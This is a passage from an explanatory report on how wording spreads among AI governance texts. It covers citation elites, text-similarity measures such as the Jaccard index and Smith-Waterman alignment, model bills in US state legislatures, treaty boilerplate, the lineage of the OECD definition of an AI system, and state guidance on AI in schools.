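For climate modelling, Asatani and colleagues could also test whether a paper's author affected its chance of being cited in policy documents, apart from its topic. They paired 2,450 papers by influential scientists with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited half of the influential scientists' papers and 28 per cent of the others. More than a third of the 258 influential scientists had also written for the IPCC. International organisations therefore seem to prefer authors they know. The researchers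 suggest that close relationships explain this, although the influential scientists' papers could also be better in ways that matching by topic misses.

The study appeared in the journal PNAS in April 2026 with a new title and some revised numbers. The influential authors are now called "Highly IGO-Cited Scientists" (IGO stands for intergovernmental organisation), and 31 per cent of those in climate modelling were IPCC authors, down from 37.6 per cent, according to the University of Tokyo's *Scientific papers cited in intergovernmental organization (IGO) documents* (2026). The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, gives a typical range across fields of 0.7 to 4.4 per cent, so the share for climate modelling may have risen slightly. The contrast with AI remains, and splitting the years into three periods made little difference to concentration.

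A few names dominate the citations much less in AI than in climate modelling, and those people write together much less often. This counts against the idea that a small group of experts supplied the ideas in AI governance texts. According to the university's summary, climate science had also reached some consensus before it got an advisory body, whereas the UN created its AI panel before AI researchers agreed on much.

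A higher percentage of authors does not necessarily mean many more people, because fields can differ in size. If AI had only a fifth as many researchers with cited work as climate modelling, 3.5 per cent of the AI researchers would be about 290 people, hardly more than the 258 climate modellers. The comparison of co-authors is safer because it uses 300 people in every field. In that comparison, leading AI authors still work together more often than chance would predict, as leading authors do in all 23 fields.

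Citations also miss much of what happens in drafting. The field that Asatani and colleagues call data science and AI covers a scientific literature, but an adviser on AI ethics may publish mainly in law or philosophy. Civil servants, lobbyists and campaigners often publish no papers. An expert can change a paragraph in a meeting, and a consultant's report may not appear in a journal database. The data also end in 2023, before the UN advisory body reported. The study is good evidence against a tight elite of AI scientists whom every organisation cites, but much weaker evidence about who took part in drafting.

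### One network or two

The absence of a core would make sense if AI experts belonged to separate communities. People who work on AI safety worry mainly about losing control of very capable systems, while people who work on AI ethics worry more about discrimination and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed.

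Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. With two communities of roughly equal size, the figure would be about half if authors ignored the division. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one community to 90.7 per cent.

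The division is probably less clean than this suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, and a paper counted as mixed if it contained a keyword from each list. Words such as "robustness" or "accountability" can appear in either kind of research. The apparent distance between the two communities therefore depends on how one treats authors with mixed records. Roytburg and Miller also suggest that policy frameworks mirror the split, but they studied only conference papers.

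Some of the drafting record fits two expert communities better than one. The EU group argued over whether to mention long-term risks, and the Bletchley summit gave the most advanced models far more attention than the Paris summit did. Two communities would tend to produce two families of documents, each with its own vocabulary, which could explain why texts use the word "safety" for such different things. But governments could produce the same pattern on their own, since summit hosts choose the agenda.

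The two sides met in the OECD's Futures group. It included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder that has paid for much AI safety research. It also included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, two organisations that campaign on present harms. The participants agreed to cover all relevant views and not to force a consensus. Members of such groups may be the policy equivalent of the few bridging authors, and would be the people to watch if the two vocabularies began to merge.

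### Advisers to several governments

Ministries, not international bodies, write national AI strategies, often with outside help. The members of the UN advisory body who have worked on strategies have mostly done so for their own governments. Carme Artigas, its co-chair, was responsible for Spain's national AI strategy. Al-Abdulkarim advised the Saudi government on its direction in AI, and Arisa Ema sat on the council behind Japan's AI principles of 2019. These people could bring international phrases into national documents, but each only in their own country. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who co-chaired a 2017 review of AI for her government, is an exception. According to her UN biography, she has also advised "various other governments", which it does not name.

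UNESCO has a more organised route from an international text to national policy. Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired the drafting of the Recommendation and later joined the group that helps put it into practice. She also sits on an ethics roundtable of the African Union's development agency. Dignum has been on UNESCO's implementation group as well. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) reports that more than 70 governments belong to a "Group of Friends" that promotes the Recommendation, and lists academic partners that include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Ghana and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Officials who ask these people and institutions for advice are likely to get advice that uses the Recommendation's vocabulary.

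Two countries' strategies may also share contributors because both ministries hired the same consultancy or nonprofit, or because a donor paid for the same advisers in both countries. A comparison of expert committees would miss these contributors.

Even then, the helper may not have written the passages that the two texts share. An adviser may draft whole chapters, or may run the workshops and leave the writing to the ministry. Donors can also influence a strategy by deciding which advisers to pay for. Some members of the Futures group worried about a related imbalance, in which the OECD makes the standards and developing countries adopt them. A researcher could separate an adviser's influence from other influences by comparing the strategies it worked on with those of neighbouring governments it did not help, and looking for phrases that appear only in the first set.

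## How copied language is measured, and what US state bills show

The 74 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's collection make 2,701 pairs, so finding phrases that only some of them share takes software. Researchers can score the similarity of a pair in several ways, some of which detect copied words and others similar ideas. The best evidence on AI texts comes from the United States, where state legislatures publish large numbers of bills, nearly all in English and with dates and sponsors. Some of these bills have a known outside drafter. Campaign groups and companies write model bills as templates for legislators to introduce, and a few model bills are public.

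### Four ways to compare two texts

The most common method splits each text into overlapping sequences of a few words, called n-grams, and counts those the two texts share. For example, "AI systems should be transparent and explainable" and "AI systems should be transparent and fair" each contain five three-word sequences, starting with "AI systems should" and "systems should be". The first four are the same in both sentences. Dividing the four shared sequences by the six distinct ones gives a score of 0.67.

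This score is the Jaccard index. *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) defines it as the number of n-grams that appear in both texts, P and Q, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(P, Q) = |P ∩ Q| ÷ |P ∪ Q|

The score ranges from 0, for texts with no sequence in common, to 1, for texts with identical sets of sequences. Longer sequences make the test stricter. With five-word sequences, the two sentences share two out of four and score 0.5.

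One inserted word spoils every sequence that runs across it, so light editing can lower the Jaccard score a lot. Sequence alignment copes better with edits. The usual method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for matching genetic sequences. The program lays one text down the side of a grid and the other along the top. For each cell, it works out the best score of any matching passage that ends at that pair of words:

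M(i, j) = the largest of: M(i−1, j−1) + s; M(i−1, j) − 3; M(i, j−1) − 3; and 0

Here s is 3 if the two words are the same and −2 if they differ. The middle two options skip a word in one of the texts and subtract 3. The zero lets the program drop a poor match and start again further on. The highest number in the grid is the alignment score, and the program works back from that cell to recover the passage. Researchers choose the penalties. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) took the values used here from an earlier team, which had found that they worked best on 165 bills labelled by experts.

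The table compares four sentences with "AI systems should be transparent and explainable", which would score 1 and 21 against itself.

| Sentence | Jaccard index (three-word sequences) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems should be transparent and fair | 0.67 | 18 |
| AI systems should always be transparent and explainable | 0.38 | 18 |
| AI systems should not be transparent and explainable | 0.38 | 18 |
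| People must be able to understand how automated tools reach decisions | 0 | 3 |

Adding "always" and adding "not" have exactly the same effect on both scores, although one strengthens the sentence and the other reverses it.

Fuzzy sentence matching usually counts the characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one sentence into the other, then converts the count into a similarity percentage. A "partial" version compares the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one, so it can find a sentence inside a longer passage. The first sentence in the table and the one with "not" would both score about 90 per cent on this measure.

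None of these methods would connect the original sentence with the paraphrase in the last row. Sentence embeddings probably would. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, having learned to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. A program then compares two lists, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v ÷ (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), an experiment on how pairs of people learn to describe the same shapes, uses embeddings to measure shared meaning and the Jaccard index as a stricter test, since the index counts only exact word matches.

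Researchers can also take the cosine of two lists of n-gram counts, which measures shared wording, not shared meaning. The transparent-and-fair sentence scores 0.8 this way and 0.67 on the Jaccard index, so a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

The average cosine similarity over every pair of texts in a group measures how alike the group is, and repeating the calculation for later texts would measure convergence. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses this average to study how much the answers of language models resemble one another. It also averages over pairs to measure shared wording, because a measure that pools all the n-grams changes with the number of texts. Averaging over pairs would suit AI strategies too, since the number published varies so much from year to year.

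Two ministries with the same problem could easily write sentences with close embeddings without any contact, but they are much less likely to produce the same run of 15 words. A study of shared drafters therefore most needs stricter measures of shared wording, and can use embeddings to find paraphrases that those measures miss.

### Why a high score can mislead

Much of the matching text in laws is boilerplate, the standard wording that drafters use whatever the subject. Linder and colleagues cite two bills, from Alaska and North Carolina, on a "compact for a balanced budget". Their best-matching passages share 13 words, but eight of those are procedural, such as "is amended by adding". To correct for this, the researchers compared the vocabulary of each matching passage with that of 1,000 others picked at random, and cut its score in proportion to the average resemblance. A passage with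 a raw score of 100 and an average resemblance of 0.6 would be cut to 40.

This correction could understate copying in AI texts, because it gives the least weight to the most widely copied phrases. If a few drafters had made the phrase "trustworthy AI" popular, it would now appear in so many documents that the program would discount it as boilerplate.

Quotation also raises similarity scores. A strategy that prints the OECD Principles in a box will match the OECD text closely, and so will a report that quotes them to criticise them. Analysts can remove quotations or count them separately as citations, as Palladino did.

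Translation can hide copying or create the appearance of it. Two translators may choose different English words for the same borrowed sentence, or one program may turn two different sentences into the same English. Most researchers avoid the problem by using only English texts, which leaves out many countries. Counting words is also harder in some languages. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* uses sequences of characters because Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words.

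Two texts may also match because both borrowed from a third. Tax treaties between pairs of countries take about 60 per cent of their text, on average, from a model convention published by the UN. But *Main Act or Side Show?* (Alschner, Elsig and Wüthrich 2022) points out that the UN had drawn on the OECD's model, so part of the UN's apparent influence is the OECD's. Similarly, two countries with matching AI definitions could both have used the OECD's definition without looking at each other's laws. An analyst can set aside everything in the common source and see what the two texts still share, especially any shared departures from that source.

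A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show who copied whom. Dates usually help, but they can mislead. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, found annexes listing Colombian entities and goods in a 2008 trade agreement between Canada and Peru. Canada was also negotiating with Colombia at the time and signed an agreement with Colombia a week later. The signature dates make the Colombian agreement look like the copy, but the misplaced annexes suggest that someone had pasted from a Colombian draft into the Peruvian text.

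### Whether text reuse tracks policy

Copied wording matters less if bills with similar wording do different things. Linder and colleagues tested whether they do, using about 500,000 bills introduced in state legislatures between 2008 and 2015. Aligning every bill with every other would have taken too much computing, so they aligned each bill only with the 500 most similar ones found by a search engine. They left out pairs from the same state. Most of the resulting 225 million or so alignments were short. The median score was 18, equivalent to six matching words, and only about 0.6 per cent scored above 100.

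One test used tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan service for legislators, lists bills on the same policy. The researchers found 1,000 of the listed bills in their collection and checked whether high-scoring pairs came from the same table. Pairs that scored above 100 usually did, but most pairs from the same table scored far lower, so the method missed them. On a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often high-scoring pairs shared a table with how many same-table pairs the method found, alignment scored 0.17. That was only slightly above the 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary, while guessing scored 0.06.

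In another test, pairs of states had total alignment scores about 46 per cent higher if one had a history of adopting the other's policies. Earlier researchers had inferred this history from the order in which states adopted laws over 35 years. The remaining test compared the politics of the bills' sponsors. Ideology made almost no difference to the score for a typical pair of bills, but among the highest-scoring pairs, scores were clearly higher when the sponsors had similar politics.

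These results are good evidence that bills with long shared passages have similar policies. They don't indicate that bills without shared passages have different policies, since legislators can easily write the same rule in other words. Finding little copying between two AI laws is therefore only weak evidence that their drafters worked independently.

Linder and colleagues also found that Republican bills from different states resembled one another more than Democratic bills did. About 0.66 per cent of Republican pairs scored above 100, against 0.43 per cent of Democratic pairs. They attribute this to Republican voters' more uniform ideology. Shared drafters could produce the same pattern if an organisation circulated model bills mainly among Republicans, and they did not try to separate the two explanations.

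Gray and her co-authors (2018) compared the texts of laws on 12 policies that spread across the 50 states between 1982 and 2014. They found that less professional legislatures, which have fewer resources for writing their own bills, copied more from states that had acted earlier. This makes it more plausible that some African governments used the African Union's strategy as a template for strategies they wrote later.

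### Copied wording in treaties

Treaties are the closest precedent for international AI texts, because governments negotiate them and international organisations publish models for them. Copying is normal in treaties. Allee and Elsig compared each of 211 bilateral trade agreements with all those signed earlier or in the same year, counting any run of five or more identical words as a match. The median agreement took 69 per cent of its text from a single existing one. Requiring whole sentences to match lowered the average overlap by only about ten percentage points.

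Alschner and colleagues studied how much of the models published by international organisations ends up in the treaties that governments sign, a question closer to the one about AI. They compared investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, with six models from bodies such as the OECD. The average similarity to the models was below 40 per cent in every year, and no government had copied one wholesale. Tax treaties took about 70 per cent of their text from the OECD's tax model. The OECD published both kinds of model within a few years of each other, so its reputation for expertise cannot explain the difference.

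Particular clauses did spread, however. Hundreds of investment treaties reproduce the OECD's 1967 wording on key protections, including "fair and equitable treatment", from a draft convention that never became a treaty. A 2006 model from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a nongovernmental organisation, introduced new language on investors' responsibilities, and some governments later copied it word for word. If AI governance documents follow the same pattern, comparing individual clauses could reveal a lot of copying that a comparison of whole documents would mostly miss.

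None of this shows what the copying depends on. The most useful study of that question is *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, by Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal. They extracted the labour rights and environmental clauses from 348 English-language trade agreements signed between 1989 and 2009. After removing country names and similar words, they compared the five-word sequences in every pair of clauses using the cosine measure, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as shared boilerplate. That threshold is fairly demanding, since two American labour clauses that differ by only a few words, one from an agreement with Jordan and the other from one with Central America, score 0.65.

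They then used a statistical network model to estimate which pairs of agreements were likely to share boilerplate. The model accounted for the time between the agreements, whether they came from the same region, and whether their full texts were alike. If two agreements had no country in common, their odds of sharing boilerplate were about 80 per cent lower for labour and about 88 per cent lower for the environment. Having a rich country on both sides made no clear difference. Agreements with no common member did occasionally share text. For example, a 1996 agreement between Canada and Chile shares environmental wording with a 2003 agreement between Panama and Taiwan.

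Treaty wording therefore seems to spread mainly through a party that was present at both negotiations. The expert-community view predicts this pattern for people, but the study measured countries. A country brings its own negotiators, lawyers, laws and interests to each negotiation, and these data don't show which of them led to the reuse of the text.

### Three model bills in American legislatures

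The fullest study of copied language in AI legislation is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. The researchers used keywords to find 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 240 were from Congress and the rest were from the states and Washington, D.C.

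The researchers compared these bills with three model bills. One is a text, obtained by journalists, that the human resources company Workday reportedly wrote and promoted. Another is the Online Civil Rights Act, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a campaign group. The third is by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for state legislators. A program split each text into sentences, ignored those under ten words, and searched the legislation for each remaining sentence of a model bill. The researchers called a bill highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model bill scored 80 per cent or more on the partial fuzzy measure.

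| Model bill | Public since | Matches 2023 | Matches 2024 | Matches early 2025 | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington state 1 |
| Workday | March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington state 1 each |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

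At most 25 of the 1,804 bills matched, or about 1.4 per cent. Copying in general could be more common, because the study compared the bills only with these three texts and not with each other. A bill copied from another state would not show up unless it also resembled one of the models. The researchers shortened the 245 longest bills to the passages around their keywords, keeping 23 per cent of the words on average, so they may have missed copied sections elsewhere in those bills. The rule also treats model bills of different lengths alike, although ten sentences could be most of a short model and a small part of a long one.

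The AI Civil Rights Act, which a senator introduced in Congress in September 2024, was based on the Lawyers' Committee's model text. The group endorsed the bill, and so did the ACLU, so one of the study's sponsors had a stake in it. The program matched almost every sentence of the bill to the model, in the same order, but found that the model's section on data security was missing. Because the source is certain, this match shows what direct copying by a known drafter looks like and gives a standard for judging less certain cases. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), the team's summary for Tech Policy Press, reports that 11 other bills share substantial language with the same model.

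The Workday bill shows how bills in different states can share a drafter who appears on no membership list. Its matches come from six states whose legislatures have no common committee, and the public learned of the connection only because reporters obtained the text. The number of matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed, though the 2025 figure covers less than four months.

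The direction of copying is hard to establish. Three of the Workday matches are from 2023, but the text became public only in March 2024. Workday may have shown its template to legislators privately, or it may have borrowed from their bills. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell which. The Lawyers' Committee's bill also has four matches from 2023, though the group published it only in December of that year. The study used the latest version of each bill, so legislators might also have added some of the language later by amendment. Comparing the first version of each bill with the model text would test that explanation.

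### Copying between states and within them

The ACLU and Brown study starts from known templates. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, instead looks for any similarity among more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Kim found four patterns. Legislators reintroduced their own state's bills in later sessions and introduced near-duplicates within a single session. Bills in different states used similar language at about the same time. There was also limited reuse across both states and sessions, the pattern one would expect if a state waited to see another's bill before copying it.

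Kim concludes that similarity often reflects legislative routine and a wish to send a political signal, rather than the direct spread of policy. The patterns within a state fit this conclusion. A legislator whose bill fails is likely to reintroduce much the same text, and two colleagues may each want their name on a popular bill. A program that ignored state lines would count all of this as copying, even though no policy had spread between states. Linder and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding pairs of bills from the same state.

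*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper, states the result more directly: copying between states is rare and consists mostly of definitions, while repetition within states is common. The paper also covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025, and Kim lists a draft manuscript on the same subject among current projects. The two are probably the same research, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

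This evidence weighs against a strong version of the expert-community view, at least in American legislatures. If a few advisers were writing AI law for many states, the same long passages should appear in different states' bills, and mostly they don't. The evidence fits better with the view that AI texts share vocabulary more than rules. Definitions are an exception, which matters because a state that copies a definition also copies any mistakes in it.

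The results may change as researchers use larger collections. Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 about AI, roughly five times as many as Kim had. About 62 per cent of them would regulate AI, and one in four is purely procedural, setting up a task force or asking for a report. Procedural bills are likely to inflate any similarity score, since every task force needs members, a chair and a deadline. Comparing only the regulatory bills would better show whether the rules themselves spread between states.

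How far the American results apply to international texts is also uncertain. US states share a language and a legal tradition, which makes copying easier than it is between countries. But a national strategy can reuse an OECD paragraph without legal consequences, whereas a state bill has to fit into existing law.

### What a study of international AI texts would need

No published study seems to have compared the main international AI texts for copied wording and tested whether texts with shared drafters match more closely. In the closest work, Becker and colleagues compared the wording of newsroom guidelines, and the topic-model studies compared the vocabulary of national strategies, but none of them recorded who wrote the texts.

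Peacock and colleagues' design could be adapted fairly directly by replacing the shared country with a shared drafter. A researcher would count the people who helped write both texts in each pair, including secretariat staff and consultants, then test whether pairs with more shared drafters have higher copying scores than other pairs with the same language, region and date. The comparison should be between clauses, because the investment treaties as a whole contained little copied text. It should also account for whether one text openly cites the other, and for wording that both could have taken from the OECD.

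The main international bodies are too few for this, since five bodies give only ten pairs, and in at least three of those pairs the two bodies share no members. The 74 English-language strategies would give enough pairs, but governments seldom publish the names of everyone who worked on a strategy. Most of the work would be compiling those names, probably from interviews and records of consultancy contracts.

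The pairs are also not independent, because one unusual strategy affects all 73 of its comparisons, which ordinary statistical tests would count as 73 separate findings. Linder and colleagues dealt with this by randomly shuffling the states' links 5,000 times and checking how often chance produced a relationship as strong as the real one. The same method could be applied to drafters.

Even a strong relationship between shared experts and similar wording might have another cause, since governments may hire experts whose language they already like. Checking whether a phrase entered the drafts before or after the expert arrived would help to separate these explanations. Alschner and colleagues warn that influence through meetings and research reports rarely leaves traces in the wording, so finding no relationship would be evidence against copying by shared drafters but not against their influence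 in general.

A smaller test could use a handful of documents. In early 2019, the EU's expert group was revising its draft guidelines while the OECD's group, which shared two members with it, was finishing its own proposal. If the OECD released its working drafts from those months, a researcher could check them for sentences that the EU group added or changed after its draft.

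## Copied language traced to its source: definitions, school guidance and state laws

Researchers can trace some copied wording without seeing unpublished drafts, because the source is public and the copies keep its peculiarities. The best-documented case is the legal definition of an AI system, which passed from a textbook to an OECD committee and then into European and American laws. Researchers can also identify sources for American guidance on AI in schools and for three state laws on the most powerful AI models.

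### The definition of an AI system

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes AI in terms of agents. An agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as a car's engine and brakes. Its "agent function" is a mathematical mapping from everything it has perceived to an action. The book distinguishes this function from the "agent program", the software that implements it on a particular machine.

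The OECD subgroup responsible for defining AI adopted this scheme and acknowledged the source. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) compares the book's diagram with the OECD's and finds that the main terms match but have new names: the "agent" became an "AI system", and the "agent function" became "operational logic". Neither Russell nor Norvig is on the OECD list of members and contributors, so the scheme reached the group through their book.

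Under the experts' definition, an AI system works towards set objectives by making recommendations, predictions or decisions that can change its surroundings. It perceives environments, abstracts its perceptions into models, and uses the models to work out options. The shorter definition that ministers adopted in May 2019 omits these three steps and specifies that the objectives are "human-defined". The OECD revised the ministers' definition in November 2023. Later texts copied one of these versions, and small differences in wording show which one.

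| Text | Objectives | Outputs, in order | Environments | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | human-defined | predictions, recommendations, decisions | real or virtual | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | human-defined | predictions, recommendations, decisions | real or virtual | not mentioned |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | human-defined | content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | those the system interacts with | not mentioned |
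| OECD, November 2023 | explicit or implicit | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | physical or virtual | systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness |
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | explicit or implicit | content, decisions, predictions, recommendations | physical or virtual | not mentioned |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | explicit or implicit | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | physical or virtual | systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness |
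| EU AI Act, 2024 | explicit or implicit | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | physical or virtual | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; may adapt |

The American act of 2020 includes the three steps in almost the experts' words, although the adopted Recommendation does not. The act's drafters almost certainly used the expert group's paper or another OECD publication that repeated it. Officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation had sat in the group and may have pointed Congress to the paper, but it was public, so the drafters could have found it without them. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledged in its 2023 risk framework that it had adapted its definition from the OECD's and from a standard by ISO, the international standards body. The resulting phrase, "an engineered or machine-based system", takes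 "engineered" from ISO and "machine-based" from the OECD.

The wording of the AI definition moved back and forth between the EU and the OECD. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act took "human-defined objectives" from the OECD and added "content" to the outputs. In March 2023, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, members of the European Parliament agreed on what was effectively the OECD's text. The OECD then revised that text to include "content", which the Commission had used two and a half years earlier. The OECD would probably have added the word anyway, a year after ChatGPT, but its explanatory memorandum said the revision would support alignment with work under way in the EU. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the EU would adopt the new version. The final Act combined it with the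 old one, keeping the phrase about systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy, which the OECD had just deleted.

Contact between officials probably mattered most at this stage, since two institutions can hardly adjust their drafts to each other without it. Two Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, had belonged to the OECD's original group.

In the other cases, shared members explain little. The EU's High-Level Expert Group shared two people with the OECD's group, yet it wrote its own definition and published it six weeks before ministers adopted the OECD's. That definition describes AI systems as "software (and possibly also hardware) systems" that perceive, reason and choose the best action, which is close to the textbook's scheme in different words. UNESCO, whose assistant director-general had been in the OECD's group, defined AI systems as "information-processing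 technologies". Colorado's legislature had no member in the group but copied the OECD's 2023 text closely, though it put the outputs in alphabetical order and dropped the sentence on autonomy. The Council of Europe's negotiators changed "can influence" to "may influence", and the treaty's explanatory report credits the OECD. For this definition, access to the published text mattered more than membership in the group that wrote it.

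### Ambiguities and corrections that spread with it

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether the definition's faults had also spread. They screened 896 academic papers, 37 of which met their criteria, and manually reviewed more than 80 laws, standards and policy documents. They conclude that most official definitions derive from the textbook and the OECD's 2019 paper, and that the OECD's later revisions made the ambiguities worse.

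Their main complaint is about the word "model". In the OECD's 2019 paper, a model represented the environment, as a map represents a city, while the operational logic turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and replaced "operational logic" with "AI model", though the written definition still described a representation. The 2024 explanatory memorandum describes a model as a component that makes inferences, as a representation, and as a function from inputs to outputs. The textbook had kept these ideas separate, so the confusion arose in the copying. Engineers added to it, since they now call a large language model a "model" although it is not obviously a model of anything.

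The distinction between a model and a system has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act gives different duties to companies that supply models and companies that supply systems, but it defines "general-purpose AI model" without clearly defining "model". If a company alters a model it bought, it may be unclear whether it has changed the model or only the system around it. A Chinese court faced a related question over AlienChat, a chatbot app that produced obscene material. It found the app's developers at fault, not the underlying model, because the app's own components had elicited the material.

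Sun and colleagues propose replacement definitions, so they have some reason to dwell on the faults of the existing ones. Their cases are also better evidence that unclear terms can matter in court than that the OECD's wording caused a bad decision. For example, they accept that countries reached different outcomes on the facial recognition company Clearview AI mainly because their privacy laws differ.

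Corrections to the definition spread by the same route. The 2019 definition assumed that people set a system's objectives and did not mention text or images as outputs. The 2023 revision changed both, and by the summer of 2024 the EU, the Council of Europe and Colorado had adopted the new wording. OECD's *What is AI?* explains that objectives can be implicit in rules or in training data. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights without containing the goal of avoiding accidents, and a language model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up objectives its engineers don't know about.

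By then Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, was personally involved. He wrote a public explanation of the revision after the OECD's LinkedIn post about it attracted a record number of comments. He also co-chaired the group described in the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). This does not show that he wrote any of the revised wording.

*Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, traces the definition's history for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. Some experts think the revision made the definition worse. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, objects that "implicit objectives" is unclear and that "infers" suggests thinking. She points out that an ordinary weather forecast based on physics equations would count as AI, and that the definition leaves out training data, which people often created and may have rights over. She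 also dislikes the loss of "human-defined", because it removes the people who build AI from the definition. The OECD's explanation answers that last point by stating that every system's objectives trace back to a human, but legislators copied the definition into their laws without the explanation.

The revision also did not change texts that had already copied the old version. The American act of 2020 still has the 2019 wording, and Presidents Biden and Trump repeated its definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Nathan Walker of Rutgers University, who wrote the entry on the act, thinks people could misread the definition as excluding generative AI and wants Congress to update it. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office cited an even older definition, from a defence act, which described AI in terms of acting and thinking like a human.

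A legislature that copies a definition has to copy it again whenever the source improves. A law could avoid this by referring to whatever definition the OECD currently uses, but then an international committee could change the law's scope without a vote in parliament.

Lists of adopters can exaggerate how far wording has spread. Custis, who wrote the entry on the 2019 text, lists Canada's directive on automated decision-making among the documents that used it. But the Canadian definition covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", and it shares almost no wording with the OECD's. She also lists the EU's AI Act, but most of its definition follows the 2023 version.

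### School guidance and the TeachAI template

ChatGPT reached American classrooms before schools had rules for it, and state education departments wrote their own guidance. Oregon published the earliest in August 2023. By the end of August 2026, 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued guidance. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studies the latest version of all 36 documents, 1,539 pages in total, and records which topics each document covers and whom it cites and credits.

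Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, an initiative that the nonprofit Code.org helped to launch in 2023. TeachAI publishes a toolkit with a guidance template that schools and governments can adapt. Wyoming's guidance uses the template word for word, and West Virginia's and Utah's adapt it.

Memon and colleagues looked for unacknowledged copying by counting shared runs of words. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 shared sentences that were identical or nearly so. The phrases overlap, so the first figure overstates the number of separate shared passages. A single identical passage of 30 words contains 21 ten-word phrases, and a passage that appears in three documents may count once for each pair. At 300 words a page, the documents would contain about 460,000 words. The counts also don't show who copied whom, and some matches may come from federal law or another common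 source. The documents do contain copied language, but it is concentrated in a few of them.

Most of the documents otherwise rely on different sources. Of the 328 sources the researchers identified, 219 are cited by only one state. The average Jaccard index over all 630 pairs was 0.13 when calculated from shared sources instead of shared word sequences. At that level, two states with 19 sources each, the median, would share about four. Four sources are cited by at least 27 states each: two federal privacy laws (FERPA and COPPA), the US Department of Education and TeachAI. A typical pair of states may share little beyond these.

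Neighbouring states do not share more sources than distant ones. The average overlap was slightly lower within the four census regions than between them, and the difference was not unusual in a test that shuffled the region labels 2,000 times. This counts against the idea that states mainly copy their neighbours. Twenty-one states cite at least one other state, 61 times in all, most often an early publisher such as Oregon, Washington or North Carolina. In 53 of those citations, the other state appears only in a footnote, a reference list or a list of resources. In the other eight, the citing state takes something specific, as Wisconsin does with material it describes as "borrowed from" Washington.

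Shared topics have a different explanation. Of the 36 documents, 35 cover data privacy and 35 cover academic integrity. Memon and colleagues suggest that privacy is so common partly because states could cite existing student privacy laws. They also tested whether the topics followed local conditions and found that they mostly didn't. For example, the states that mention rural or underserved schools tend, if anything, to have smaller rural populations. The exception is that states with more Native American pupils are more likely to discuss tribal communities. With only 36 documents, however, the tests could easily miss a modest relationship.

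The people who wrote the guidance do not seem to account for the shared wording. Twenty-two documents name or describe their contributors, and together they list 565 people. Of the 491 whose employer is known, 43 per cent worked for schools or school districts, 28 per cent for state education departments and 8 per cent for nonprofits. Twenty-one of the 22 documents cite a nonprofit, but only seven list one among their contributors. An organisation can therefore supply part of a state's guidance by publishing a template, without taking part in the drafting.

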